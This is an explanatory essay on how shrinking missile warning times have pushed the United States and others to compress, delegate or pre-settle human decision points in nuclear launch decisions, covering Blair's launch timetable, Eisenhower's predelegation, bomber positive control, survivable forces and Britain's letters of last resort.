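# Shrinking decision time and the removal of human decision points in nuclear command and warfare

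## Decision time and the human steps in a launch decision

Nuclear command and control is the arrangement through which a state's leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The equipment and procedures behind it (sensors, communication links, command posts, the checklists that crews follow) are called NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The American NC3 consists of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing paper for members of Congress.

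A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine off the coast may take half that time or less. Detecting the missile, alerting the right people and starting a response take up most of that time. Decision time is the minutes left for a person to judge the warning and choose what to do. A decision point is a step that cannot go ahead until a person acts. Since the 1950s, weapons have become faster and warning systems have become targets. Each loss of minutes has brought pressure to drop a human step, hand it to someone of lower rank, settle it in advance or give it to a machine.

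In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains. This decision comes late in a long sequence, however. Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that it is supposed to be the culmination of a process that runs through many interdependent systems, rather than the single dramatic moment people commonly picture.

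### From sensor to silo

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the most detailed public timetable of that process. Bruce Blair was a Princeton researcher who co-founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons, and he wanted the United States to give up the rapid-launch option he described. His timings are an outsider's reconstruction, counted from the launch of a Russian missile at minute zero.

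About a minute later an American infrared satellite detects the rocket's hot plume. No human acts at this point. Rule-based software identifies the launch and its trajectory and passes the result to operators for validation, which *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes as the general practice in missile warning. By the fourth minute the warning crews must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. These crews work at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for such attacks, and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the American nuclear forces.

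A report of medium or high confidence sets off an emergency conference. Between the fourth and ninth minutes, the Pentagon's command centre, or STRATCOM if it is faster, notifies the president and dials in whichever advisers it can reach. The head of STRATCOM then takes about a minute to describe the threat, the options and the civilian deaths each option would cause, and to recommend one of them.

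Ground radars detect the missiles only after this, between the tenth and fifteenth minutes in Blair's timetable. American practice calls for two-sensor confirmation (the military calls it "dual phenomenology"), in which an attack report draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. But the president joins the call and hears the options on satellite evidence alone, and radar confirms or contradicts that evidence while he is already deliberating. A rule against waking the president until radar confirms the satellite report would add a delay of about six minutes.

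The president has from the tenth to the seventeenth minute to think and consult. He then tells the Pentagon war room which option he wants. The duty officer there asks him to prove his identity, and he answers with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This exchange takes about thirty seconds. Blair points out in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the defence secretary does not confirm the order, contrary to widespread belief. The secretary may not be on the line. In exercises, and in real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, key advisers often joined too late. Sometimes none joined, which left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. Global Zero (2020) adds that senior officials are badly placed to improvise a way to stop an order they think is mad.

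By the twentieth minute the war room has sent the launch message to submarines, bombers and missile silos simultaneously. The message, shorter than a tweet, gives the war plan, the time to fire, the codes that unlock the weapons and a further code that the crews compare with one in their safe. If the two match, the crews assume that the president gave the order, although the match shows only that the message came from a command centre holding the codes. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The silo crews need until about the twenty-second minute to authenticate the message, set targets and send the launch signals. Their missiles then take some five minutes to get away and cannot be recalled. The first Russian warheads land from the twenty-seventh minute on.

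The chain stops unless somebody acts at each of five steps: the warning crew's report, the call to the president, the president's choice, the war room's code check and the launch crew's authentication. Only the president has the job of deciding whether to retaliate. The others verify information or orders and pass them on, and Blair thought even their verifying had largely become "a rote enactment of a prepared script".

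### The time budget

The timetable amounts to a subtraction:

Decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conference + transmission + launch and escape)

Blair's figures for the terms in brackets are 1 minute, 3 minutes, 6 minutes (5 to assemble the call and 1 to brief), 3 minutes for the president's identification and the message, and 7 minutes for the crews and the missiles' escape. They total 20 minutes, which leaves the president 10 minutes of a 30-minute flight. Blair allowed the president 7 because the first warheads arrive at minute 27 in his timetable.

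Other estimates of the president's decision time differ by a factor of about five, though all assume the same half-hour missile flight. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two to three minutes at best. Blair's article on checks gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it under ten, and *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* puts it at about ten. The highest figure, "at most twelve minutes", is in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and the same Lewis, who took it from a 2012 Global Zero commission.

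Some of this gap is probably bookkeeping. A writer who starts the clock when the president picks up the phone will find several more minutes than one who starts it when the briefing ends. The rest depends on how long a launch takes once the president has chosen, and here the published numbers are far apart:

- Brown and Lewis allow two minutes for land-based missiles, which may cover only the crews' part.
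- American planners, according to Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, worked with a launch sequence of at least five minutes.
- A RAND report of 1975, among the documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), has the missiles at high altitude "about seven minutes" after the decision.
- Blair's timetable implies ten, though his article of the year before had up to 400 missiles out of their silos in under five.

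The spread matters little against a 30-minute missile, because even the slowest launch leaves several minutes, but against a submarine missile it determines whether any time is left. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) puts the flight time of such a missile as low as 10 to 15 minutes, so 12 is a reasonable working figure. Blair's 20 minutes for the other steps exceed that flight time by eight minutes. If a crisis has already brought the president onto the line and the briefing takes thirty seconds, the shortest Blair mentions, then detection, assessment and briefing take four and a half minutes instead of ten. The table gives the minutes left in each case; a minus sign means that the warhead lands before the chain is complete.

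| Minutes from the president's choice to missiles away | 30-minute missile, conference from scratch | 12-minute missile, conference from scratch | 12-minute missile, president already on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −8 | −2.5 |
| 7 | 13 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 15 | −3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | 5.5 |

If the conference has to be convened from scratch, none of the published launch times leaves the president any time to think. The table assumes that the submarine missile is heading for the silos. If it is heading for Washington and only the slower missiles are heading for the silos, the president has to get the order out before the city is hit, but the crews can finish the launch afterwards. On Blair's figures, he is still a minute short if the conference starts from scratch, and has about four and a half minutes if he is already on the line.

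Starting the conference call early therefore helps more than any faster rocket motor would. Blair says STRATCOM tries to activate the protocol before it has confirmed an attack, or even before a foreign missile has lifted off. Acting this early means acting with less certainty. He writes that even the really close calls of the Cold War did not reach the president, whereas more recently presidents have several times heard of ambiguous threats still in progress.

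### Launching early or waiting

The subtraction assumes that a state must launch its missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. Three terms describe a state's options. Launch on warning means firing back when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Launch under attack means firing back once commanders judge the attack confirmed but before it destroys the threatened missiles. Riding out an attack means absorbing the first strike and then deciding how to respond with the forces that survive. Usage is loose. Lewis defines launch under attack as firing after Russian missiles have taken off and before they destroy their targets, which would cover the first two options.

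A state that is willing and able to ride out an attack has no deadline, whatever the speed of the incoming missile. Blair's own timetable illustrates this. American submarines begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the Russian warheads have started to land, and bombers strike some eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. The seven-minute limit on the president comes from the missiles in silos and from the command posts, which sit at known addresses. Submarines on patrol, Blair writes, can wait months for direction. A submarine crew that received a launch order out of the blue would even surface to confirm it, a check that only a force with time to spare can afford. (How states came to build such forces is a history of its own.)

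Decision time therefore depends on policy as well as physics. Brown and Lewis argue that a president who wants more time has to ask for plans that hold the forces back for days or longer, in place of the requirement for a prompt response. They prefer this to "de-alerting", which means physically altering the missiles so that nobody can fire them quickly. The Obama administration considered de-alerting in 2010 and rejected it, reasoning that an adversary might attack before the United States had finished putting its missiles back on alert.

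The case against relying on delay is that the missiles may survive an attack that destroys the means of ordering their launch. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president dies before acting, getting a valid decision from a successor will be very difficult. The Institute for Defense Analyses accepts that a president can always decline to fire and keep gathering information, but holds that waiting sometimes leaves the country worse off, for instance when an attack is about to disable its forces or its command system. Blair's answer was to spend first on protecting that system and to plan for moving the president and his successors quickly to command centres that would survive. On this argument, hardened communications links and airborne command posts add decision time just as surely as earlier warning does. The argument seems stronger for the submarine force and weaker for anyone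 who thinks the silo missiles are indispensable.

Official American policy does not oblige the president to launch on warning, and the Biden administration stated in 2022 that US forces could withstand an initial attack, as Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. The president still has the option to launch early, and the crews and procedures that make it possible remain in place.

### How a decision point is lost

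Engineers and officials use three phrases to describe a person's role in an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot engage until a person selects or authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a supervisor can stop it. With humans out of the loop, it acts and no one can intervene. Since 2022, American policy has promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision on nuclear use. The three phrases don't specify whether the person has two minutes or two days to decide, so a state can formally keep every human in the loop and still lose decision points in any of four ways.

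The simplest change is removal, in which a step disappears or a machine takes over the judgement in it. Falcone and colleagues give an example from missile warning. An operator who reads radar data decides whether a missile is there, but if an algorithm reads the data instead, the operator may be told only whether an attack is in progress. Reformers sometimes propose adding steps. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defence secretary confirm that a launch order came from the president and the attorney general certify that it is legal. They limit this to first use, when no missile is yet in the air and the delay from involving two more people would not matter.

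Predelegation gives commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, typically when they can no longer reach the president. A person still makes the decision, but that person may have a narrower view of the war than the president would. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority extensively, by Blair's account, and the United States rolled the practice back at the end of the Cold War.

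A decision can also be settled in advance by a rule or plan, leaving only a choice among prepared options. Much of the American system already works this way. A preplanned option takes minutes to execute, while a new one could take hours or days to devise and carry out, and military lawyers have already vetted the target plans. Under a proposal known as "decide under attack", which Falcone and colleagues take from the retired admiral James Winnefeld, a president warned of an attack would order retaliation for a later hour and could cancel it if the warning proved false. Supporters see this as a way to keep deterrence without making everything depend on the first few minutes. Dumbacher doubts that the military would adopt it, because of problems with deterrence and with reassuring allies. It also changes the president's role from authorising a strike to vetoing one already ordered, and the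 veto works only while the president is alive and able to communicate. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy might fake an attack convincingly across several systems, provoke the order and then cut communications. They reply that a false warning leaves the other channels intact, so a cancellation could still get through.

The fourth loss, the hardest to see from outside, occurs when a decision point still exists in the procedures but the person there lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. Falcone and colleagues open with a fictional sergeant in 2028 who has under two minutes to evaluate a warning and whose new software no longer lets him look at the raw data. He must still report, but he has no grounds to disagree.

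Critics hold that the president's own step is close to this condition. General Lee Butler, a former head of the American strategic forces, said that the military never accepted riding out an attack at the operational level and built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Officers called the practice "jamming" the president. Defenders of the present posture, whose case the Congressional Research Service sets out, answer that the president can always delay, and that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. Butler's complaint is compatible with the president's formal power to delay, because it concerned what the staff and the president had rehearsed. Blair reported in 2018 that nuclear exercises still featured jamming. Brown and Lewis want the president to order exercises in which retaliation takes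 days, so that the forces practise waiting.

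## 1950–1965: from hours to minutes, and authority passed to commanders

In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that flew America's nuclear bombers, planned on taking 45 days to go to war. By the early 1960s the figure was 15 minutes. Both figures come from *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a secret history that the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for the Pentagon. SAC achieved much of the reduction itself. Its first plans required it to move aircraft, crews and supplies to overseas bases before it could attack, but by 1955 mid-air refuelling let it fly straight from the United States. Soviet missiles caused the last part of the reduction.

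Soviet bombers would have taken hours to cross the Arctic. The United States built the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars along the northern edge of the continent, to detect them. It approved the line in 1953 and had nearly finished it by 1960. Planners knew during construction that the line would be useless against intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1957.

The Air Force had asked for missile-warning radars in 1955 but dropped the idea when the estimate reached $1.3 billion. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957 it revived the plan within weeks, according to an official Air Defense Command history, Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. BMEWS, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, had three sites, at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Planners expected a Soviet missile to take 33 to 46 minutes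 to arrive, and the radars to give at least 15 minutes' notice of it. (The infrared satellites that start the clock in Blair's timetable came into service only in 1971.)

In September 1960 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group estimated that the president would have "between zero and about 15 minutes" to decide. He would have the full 15 minutes only if every part of the warning and command system worked perfectly and the enemy made no effective use of sabotage or submarine missiles. The group also calculated that some 35 Soviet missiles would have a better than 90 percent chance of destroying the entire high command, so the president might be killed before he had decided anything.

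### Sending the bombers up before deciding to attack

SAC responded to the short warning time by getting its bombers off the ground faster. Beginning in 1954, it stored nuclear bombs at bomber bases and developed an alert that kept about a third of the force ready, with bombs and fuel loaded and crews waiting. After 1957, bombers on alert were expected to take off within 15 minutes, to match the radar warning, and in the early 1960s SAC kept half its bombers at that readiness. It wanted an alarm system that would take no more than a minute and a half of those 15 minutes.

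Airborne alert went further, since bombers already in the air needed no warning to escape an attack on their bases. But it required constant flying with live weapons. SAC ended the practice in 1968, after a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule base.

Taking off quickly helped only if the crews did not have to wait for a decision to go to war. In 1957 General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, worried that he might have to launch aircraft before an order to strike arrived and then be unable to redirect them by radio. SAC's solution was "positive control", or "fail-safe". The bombers flew to a designated point outside enemy territory and turned for home unless they had received a coded order, the "go" code, to continue to their targets.

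SAC tested the rule between November 1957 and January 1958 in an exercise called Noah's Ark. Crews flew 12 general routes and tried to pick up the code from ground radio stations before they reached the turning point. Of 65 missions, 50 succeeded. Wainstein and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poorly briefed crews and deficient ground facilities. They report that SAC had a better long-range radio network working by March 1960.

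A crew that misses the message goes home, which protects against an accidental war but also lets an enemy stop the attack by silencing the radios. Nuclear explosions could black out the new network, and its transmitters were at fixed, unprotected sites.

Positive control separated the decision to launch the bombers from the decision to attack. Someone still had to decide on incomplete evidence whether to launch, but the bombers could be recalled if that decision was a mistake. The decision to attack could wait until they neared their turning points. Because the bombers were already in the air, the time needed to launch them no longer had to be subtracted from the president's decision time, as it was in the earlier calculation. Wainstein and colleagues call this a "launch on warning and recall option" and say that missiles did not offer it. With warning, a missile crew could run the countdown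 to a holding point to shorten its reaction time, but a missile could not be recalled once launched.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued throughout the 1960s for keeping bombers, stressing that warning protected aircraft and also gave leaders time to choose a response. Others expected the 15-minute alert to be a stopgap until missiles that could ride out an attack, such as those on Polaris submarines, took over. Recall also had limits, because Soviet commanders watching hundreds of bombers take off could not have known that the crews had orders to turn back.

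According to the National Security Archive, American commanders wanted the option of striking first if intelligence suggested that Moscow was preparing an attack. The first unified nuclear war plan, which Eisenhower approved in 1960, included pre-emptive options.

### The moon over Thule

The Thule radars had been in service for only a few days when they produced a major false alarm, on 5 October 1960. Each of the four antennas projected two fans of radar energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. The computer estimated an object's flight path from its positions as it rose through the fans. The designers had planned a separate tracking radar to follow suspicious objects and reduce false alarms, but Thule didn't have one until the following year.

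The rising moon returned echoes from the lower radar fan and, 20 minutes later, from the upper one. NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest. A real attack should also have produced predicted impact points, but none appeared, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. The 20-minute gap was another clue, since it was roughly half of a missile's flight time, but the official histories attribute the judgment only to the missing impact points.

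A more dramatic version circulates widely. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) describes signals of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. In Today I Found Out's popular retelling, *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, the Canadian officer Roy Slemon asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is, learns that he is at the United Nations in New York, and calls off the alert. Someone may well have asked that question, but the explanation in the two official histories has better support, and in it the outcome depends less on a lucky guess.

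Engineers changed the system so that lunar echoes no longer reached the computer. Vehicles driving near the antennas, test equipment and orbiting satellites then caused more false alarms, and each needed its own fix. Operators could discount the early ones because the reports lacked evidence that a real attack would have produced. A mistaken launch was also less dangerous in 1960 because the American force still consisted mostly of bombers, which could have been recalled.

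### What Eisenhower handed to commanders

A recall rule does not help if nobody is alive to send the order. The president alone had decided on nuclear use since August 1945, when Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. A written policy made this formal in 1948 (Wellerstein 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*). Predelegation, which gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, was an exception to that policy.

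In the mid-1950s Eisenhower first let commanders use nuclear weapons to defend American airspace. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, and in late 1959 he approved the detailed instructions that put it into effect. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the heads of SAC and of the American commands in Europe and the Atlantic among the recipients. The National Security Archive (2001) also names the secretary of defence.

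The instructions treated some uses differently from others. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a summary for President Johnson that distinguishes the cases below. The National Security Archive obtained the summary's release in 1998.

| Circumstance | What the commander could do | Contact with the president |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or submarines about to fire on the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | Not required beforehand |
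| Soviet attack on US forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack | Every effort to consult first, so far as the survival of the command allowed |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | SAC's commander could order an attack on Soviet territory | Only if the president could not be reached |

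Eisenhower thought that using a nuclear weapon against a military target far from any city was "a very much less serious matter" than the other cases. His rule for forces abroad was the loosest in practice. A commander could use nuclear weapons if he could not reach the president or had to act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat. The instructions also did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on those forces. Burr gives the example of a sudden conventional invasion of West Germany, to which the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons. That would have been predelegated first use, consistent with NATO's plans to use nuclear weapons early in a major war.

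The safeguards were mostly a matter of wording and trust:

- An attack had to threaten US territory or major forces, which ruled out a nuclear reply to a border incident.
- The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or his successor.
- A commander could not pass it further down, for instance to the general in charge of an army in Germany, without the president's specific approval.
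- A draft of February 1957, which appears on the website President and the Bomb, in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, limited use to the size and number of weapons, and to the military targets, that were necessary. It also required an immediate report to the president.

Eisenhower worked on the text himself. He said in 1958 that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he tightened later drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also told the Pentagon's second-ranking official to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak to the allies, who might then restrict American weapons on their soil or even try to expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by restricting the document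 to six or seven commanders, each of whom would have to certify that he had shown it to nobody.

The predelegation stayed secret until the early 1980s. Even the classified history of 1975 described presidents as reluctant to predelegate. The documents confirm this reluctance but show that Eisenhower did it anyway. Part of the 1959 text was still secret in 2001 because the Pentagon said it related to war plans still in force, so the exceptions may have been wider than the published passages suggest.

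The Joint Chiefs wanted to go further. If the president could not act, the decision was supposed to pass to his political successors, but the Chiefs thought this would take too long and considered some of those officials unqualified. In October 1960 they proposed that in the worst emergencies command should pass from the president and vice-president to the secretary of defence and his deputy, and then to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the senior service chief.

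They also suggested an "explicit retaliatory doctrine". Political and military leaders would agree on specific responses in advance, and a surviving commander would use displays of nuclear explosions on American soil to judge when the attack had reached the point that called for one. The commander would still have given the order, but only by matching a display to a rule. Because the doctrine relied on actual explosions rather than radar reports, a moonrise could not have triggered a response. Wainstein and colleagues object that the Chiefs made no provision for political control over the decision.

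### Kennedy, Johnson and the locks

Kennedy let Eisenhower's instructions stand, and Johnson approved essentially the same ones in March 1964. That autumn his opponent, Barry Goldwater, made predelegation an election issue, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

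The Kennedy administration made it less likely that commanders would need the authority. It set up a permanently staffed command centre in the Pentagon, with alternates on a cruiser and in converted tanker aircraft. It also tried to replace a single all-out response with a range of options, which meant waiting to see what kind of attack was under way. Wainstein and colleagues call this a reversal of the earlier drive for speed, but doubt that the command system could have supported it except in a limited attack that spared the command posts. Officials repeatedly studied the problem of a missing president without settling it.

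In the first years after 1945, the strongest check on the military's use of nuclear weapons was physical, because Truman kept the bombs in civilian hands. That check had gone by the mid-1950s, when bombs were kept at bomber bases and with forces overseas, and Eisenhower's restrictions depended on officers obeying them. Permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code, addressed this weakness. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, some of which allied crews would have delivered in a war.

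Officers who resisted the locks feared, as those who favored predelegation did, that an attack on Washington could leave loyal crews unable to use their weapons. A lock that stops a thief or a rogue crew also stops a loyal crew that does not receive the code. With locks, the president has to decide who else holds the codes, and anyone who has them can use the weapons, whatever the written instructions say. Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that SAC had set the unlock codes on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied that such a code was ever used. If Blair was right, the locks restricted no one for more than a decade.

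### Where each decision ended up

Most of the early responses to lost time moved a decision from one person to another, but the president gave up less authority than the word "predelegation" suggests. He kept the authority to order an attack as long as anyone could reach him, and positive control made this easier because the bombers could take off before he decided. People at NORAD still judged whether a radar report was real. SAC took over the decision to get the bombers airborne. Senior commanders gained the power to fire on approaching bombers and submarines without asking, and to retaliate if they could not reach the president. At least in Europe, the locks restored a physical barrier that the dispersal of weapons had removed.

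No decision to use nuclear weapons was handed to a machine in these years. The Joint Chiefs' retaliatory doctrine would have come closest, but there is no sign that a president adopted it. However, the arrangement that best protected the president's decision depended on aircraft that could turn back, and by the mid-1960s the United States was putting a growing share of its warheads on missiles, which could not be recalled after launch.

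## From 1958: forces that can absorb an attack and answer later

Positive control gave the president time because bombers could turn back. Missiles can't be recalled, so a state that relies on them needs another way to gain time. The main alternative to deciding faster is to build forces that can absorb a first strike and answer later. The best-known early argument for this is *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) by Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force.

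In the late 1950s many Western politicians and writers believed that nuclear weapons had already made a major war nearly impossible, since any attacker would suffer terribly in return. Wohlstetter thought they should count only the weapons that would survive an attack, because only those could deter one, and even a large force might have almost none left.

Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that it would be madness for Russia to attack with ten thousand missiles if America had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, each would have roughly a one in a million chance of surviving. He didn't show his calculation, but the figure is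 easy to reproduce. If each of *n* warheads independently destroys a target with probability *p*, the target survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a thousand missiles aimed at each base, that is about one in a million even if each missile has only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying the bomber.

Buying more bombers was a poor way to ensure that enough survived an attack. A squadron and its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one enemy missile costing about sixteen million could destroy it on the ground. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Albert Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a response to his essay from the Air Force's supporters, agreed that the force had to absorb the first blow but concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming".

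Whether forces can survive an attack also affects how long leaders can wait. If each side could destroy the other's forces by firing first, Wohlstetter wrote, the two would be like gunfighters in a Western, and any delay would be extremely risky. If enough of each force would survive, neither side would have to hurry and both could take precautions against accidental war. He admitted that some ways of protecting a force, such as higher alert, dispersal and constant movement, made an accident somewhat more likely. He also expected leaders to want much clearer evidence before launching a missile than before sending up a bomber.

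In his account, a retaliatory force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy its targets. A weapon that did well on one of these counts often did badly on another. Polaris, the missile submarine the Navy was then developing, would be very hard to find, but orders might not reach it, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio and destroy the communication centres.

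### Hiding, hardening and moving

The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. A submarine survives because the enemy doesn't know where it is, and it is as hard to find an hour after an attack begins as it was before.

The Air Force put the Minuteman missile, which entered service in 1962, in silos, underground concrete tubes with heavy lids. It spaced the silos miles apart so that one warhead could not destroy two. But the silos' locations were known, so they protected their missiles only if incoming warheads landed far enough away, and Soviet missiles became more accurate.

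Other states put missiles on trucks. Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), an annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes fixed and mobile versions of Russia's Yars missile. A truck is an easy target in its garrison and safe once it has left, so the owner needs some warning. Sending the trucks out, like sending up the bombers, does not commit anyone to firing, but it carries the accident risks that Wohlstetter saw in missile convoys on European roads.

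Airborne command posts protect the people who pass on the order. From 1961 to 1990 SAC kept an aircraft known as Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general on board. From the late 1960s its crew could launch Minuteman missiles by radio if an attack had destroyed the underground launch centres. Navy aircraft trailing wires several miles long could relay orders to submarines. The general still needed an order from the president or authority that a president had given in advance, so the aircraft solved the problem of transmission but not the problem of a dead president. (The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to deal with both.)

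### What waiting costs

The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos, each with one warhead. Applying the same formula to all of them gives the number an attacker should expect to survive:

Surviving missiles = 400 × (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the attacker aims two warheads at each silo and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying it, the silo has a 4 percent chance of surviving (0.2 × 0.2). About 16 missiles are left. The table shows the results for other values.

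| Warheads aimed at each silo | Warheads the attacker uses | Survivors if *p* = 0.7 | Survivors if *p* = 0.8 | Survivors if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 800 | 36 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 11 | 3 | fewer than 1 |

The true value of *p* is secret, and even the attacker may not know it well, because it depends on the missile's reliability and accuracy and on the strength of the silo. The formula also assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If that is right, luck matters little, and between 8 and 24 missiles would nearly always survive in the 16-missile case. But a fault shared by a whole type of missile could leave hundreds of silos intact, the first explosion at a silo might wreck the second warhead on its way in, and nobody can rehearse an attack on this scale.

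Kristensen and Korda estimate that American submarines carried about 970 warheads in January 2026. Twelve of the fourteen boats are normally available, which gives an average of about 80 warheads each, though one or two of the twelve may also be in maintenance. Outside analysts usually put eight to ten boats at sea at any time. Eight would carry roughly 650 warheads. One boat's warheads would outnumber the 16 missiles left in the silos by about five to one.

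By these figures, a president who launches before the enemy warheads land can use 1,050 warheads, 400 from silos and 650 from submarines. One who waits has about 666. Both totals leave out bombers, which no longer stand on alert, and submarines caught in port. Waiting therefore loses 384 warheads, a little over a third of the total, all of them in silos. Saving those warheads is the only reason the president has to decide within minutes.

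How many warheads the president could lose by waiting depends on how many each missile carries. The United States has about 400 more warheads in storage that would fit its silo missiles. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian deployed warheads, expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and Korda think the Trump administration may decide to load more. If it loaded all of them, the same attack with 800 warheads would destroy about 768 American warheads instead of 384. A missile with several warheads is also better for attacking silos, since it can threaten up to ten of them. For both reasons, Kristensen and Korda write, such missiles can put leaders under pressure to fire first in a crisis.

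### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force and keeps at least one on patrol at all times, so it has had to plan for a crew outliving the government. On taking office, a prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one to be kept in a safe on each submarine. The captain may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government, including the people the prime minister chose to decide in his or her place.

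The navy has never published the full list of checks a captain would make. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The reported choices are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to leave the decision to the captain, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said that he would have ordered retaliation if he had judged it necessary, and that he could never have forgiven himself.

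The prime minister writes the letter in advance, but does so alone, with time to think and no radar warning to react to. The letter lapses when the prime minister leaves office, unlike a war plan, which may stay in force for decades. If it leaves the choice to the captain, it amounts to predelegation. The letter works only because a British crew, as far as is publicly known, can fire without a code from ashore. The kind of lock that Kennedy ordered for weapons in Europe would defeat its purpose.

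The weakness is that the prime minister writes before knowing anything about the war. The captain may not know much either, including who attacked or whether the fighting has stopped. The practice also depends on keeping a submarine at sea, which has become harder. Kristensen and Korda report that British patrols have lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years because refits of the other boats overran. They think the long patrols may have contributed to accidents and operating errors.

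### Objections to waiting

A force may survive and still receive no orders. Submerged submarines listen to very low frequency radio, which carries little information and needs enormous transmitters on shore. An enemy knows where these are and could destroy them with a few warheads. Cyberattack is now another way to break the links. The usual reply is that the damage need not be permanent, because a relay aircraft has weeks to get one short message to the submarines, whereas a message to the silos has to arrive within minutes. This reply is convincing about radio, but it doesn't solve the problem of a president who has been killed.

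Talking with a submarine is harder than sending it an order. A boat that transmits may reveal its position, so commanders can't easily ask what it has fired or adjust its instructions as a war develops. Kristensen and Korda point out that submarines close to an enemy's coast can hit the enemy much sooner than missiles from the American interior. So although submarines let their own government wait, they can leave the opposing government almost no time to respond.

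Limited attacks raise a separate difficulty. If an enemy used one or two small nuclear weapons against a base or an army, a president might want to respond on the same scale within hours, to show that going further would be a mistake. The United States now puts one or two missiles with low-yield warheads on each submarine on patrol, which partly meets this need. An attack of that size doesn't threaten the silos, so the pressure to act quickly would come from events on the battlefield. Wohlstetter had expected a limited nuclear war to move so fast that leaders would have to hand authority to local commanders, and he cited this as a reason to spend more on conventional forces.

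Supporters see the vulnerability of silos as useful. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that only multiple strikes from high-yield warheads could destroy a silo, so an attacker would have to commit a very large number of warheads and would provoke the large American response it was trying to avoid. The number of warheads needed would indeed be large. Two per silo would use about half of the roughly 1,600 that Russia deploys on long-range ballistic missiles, and would destroy fewer than 400 American warheads. China, with about 620 warheads in total, couldn't mount such an attack.

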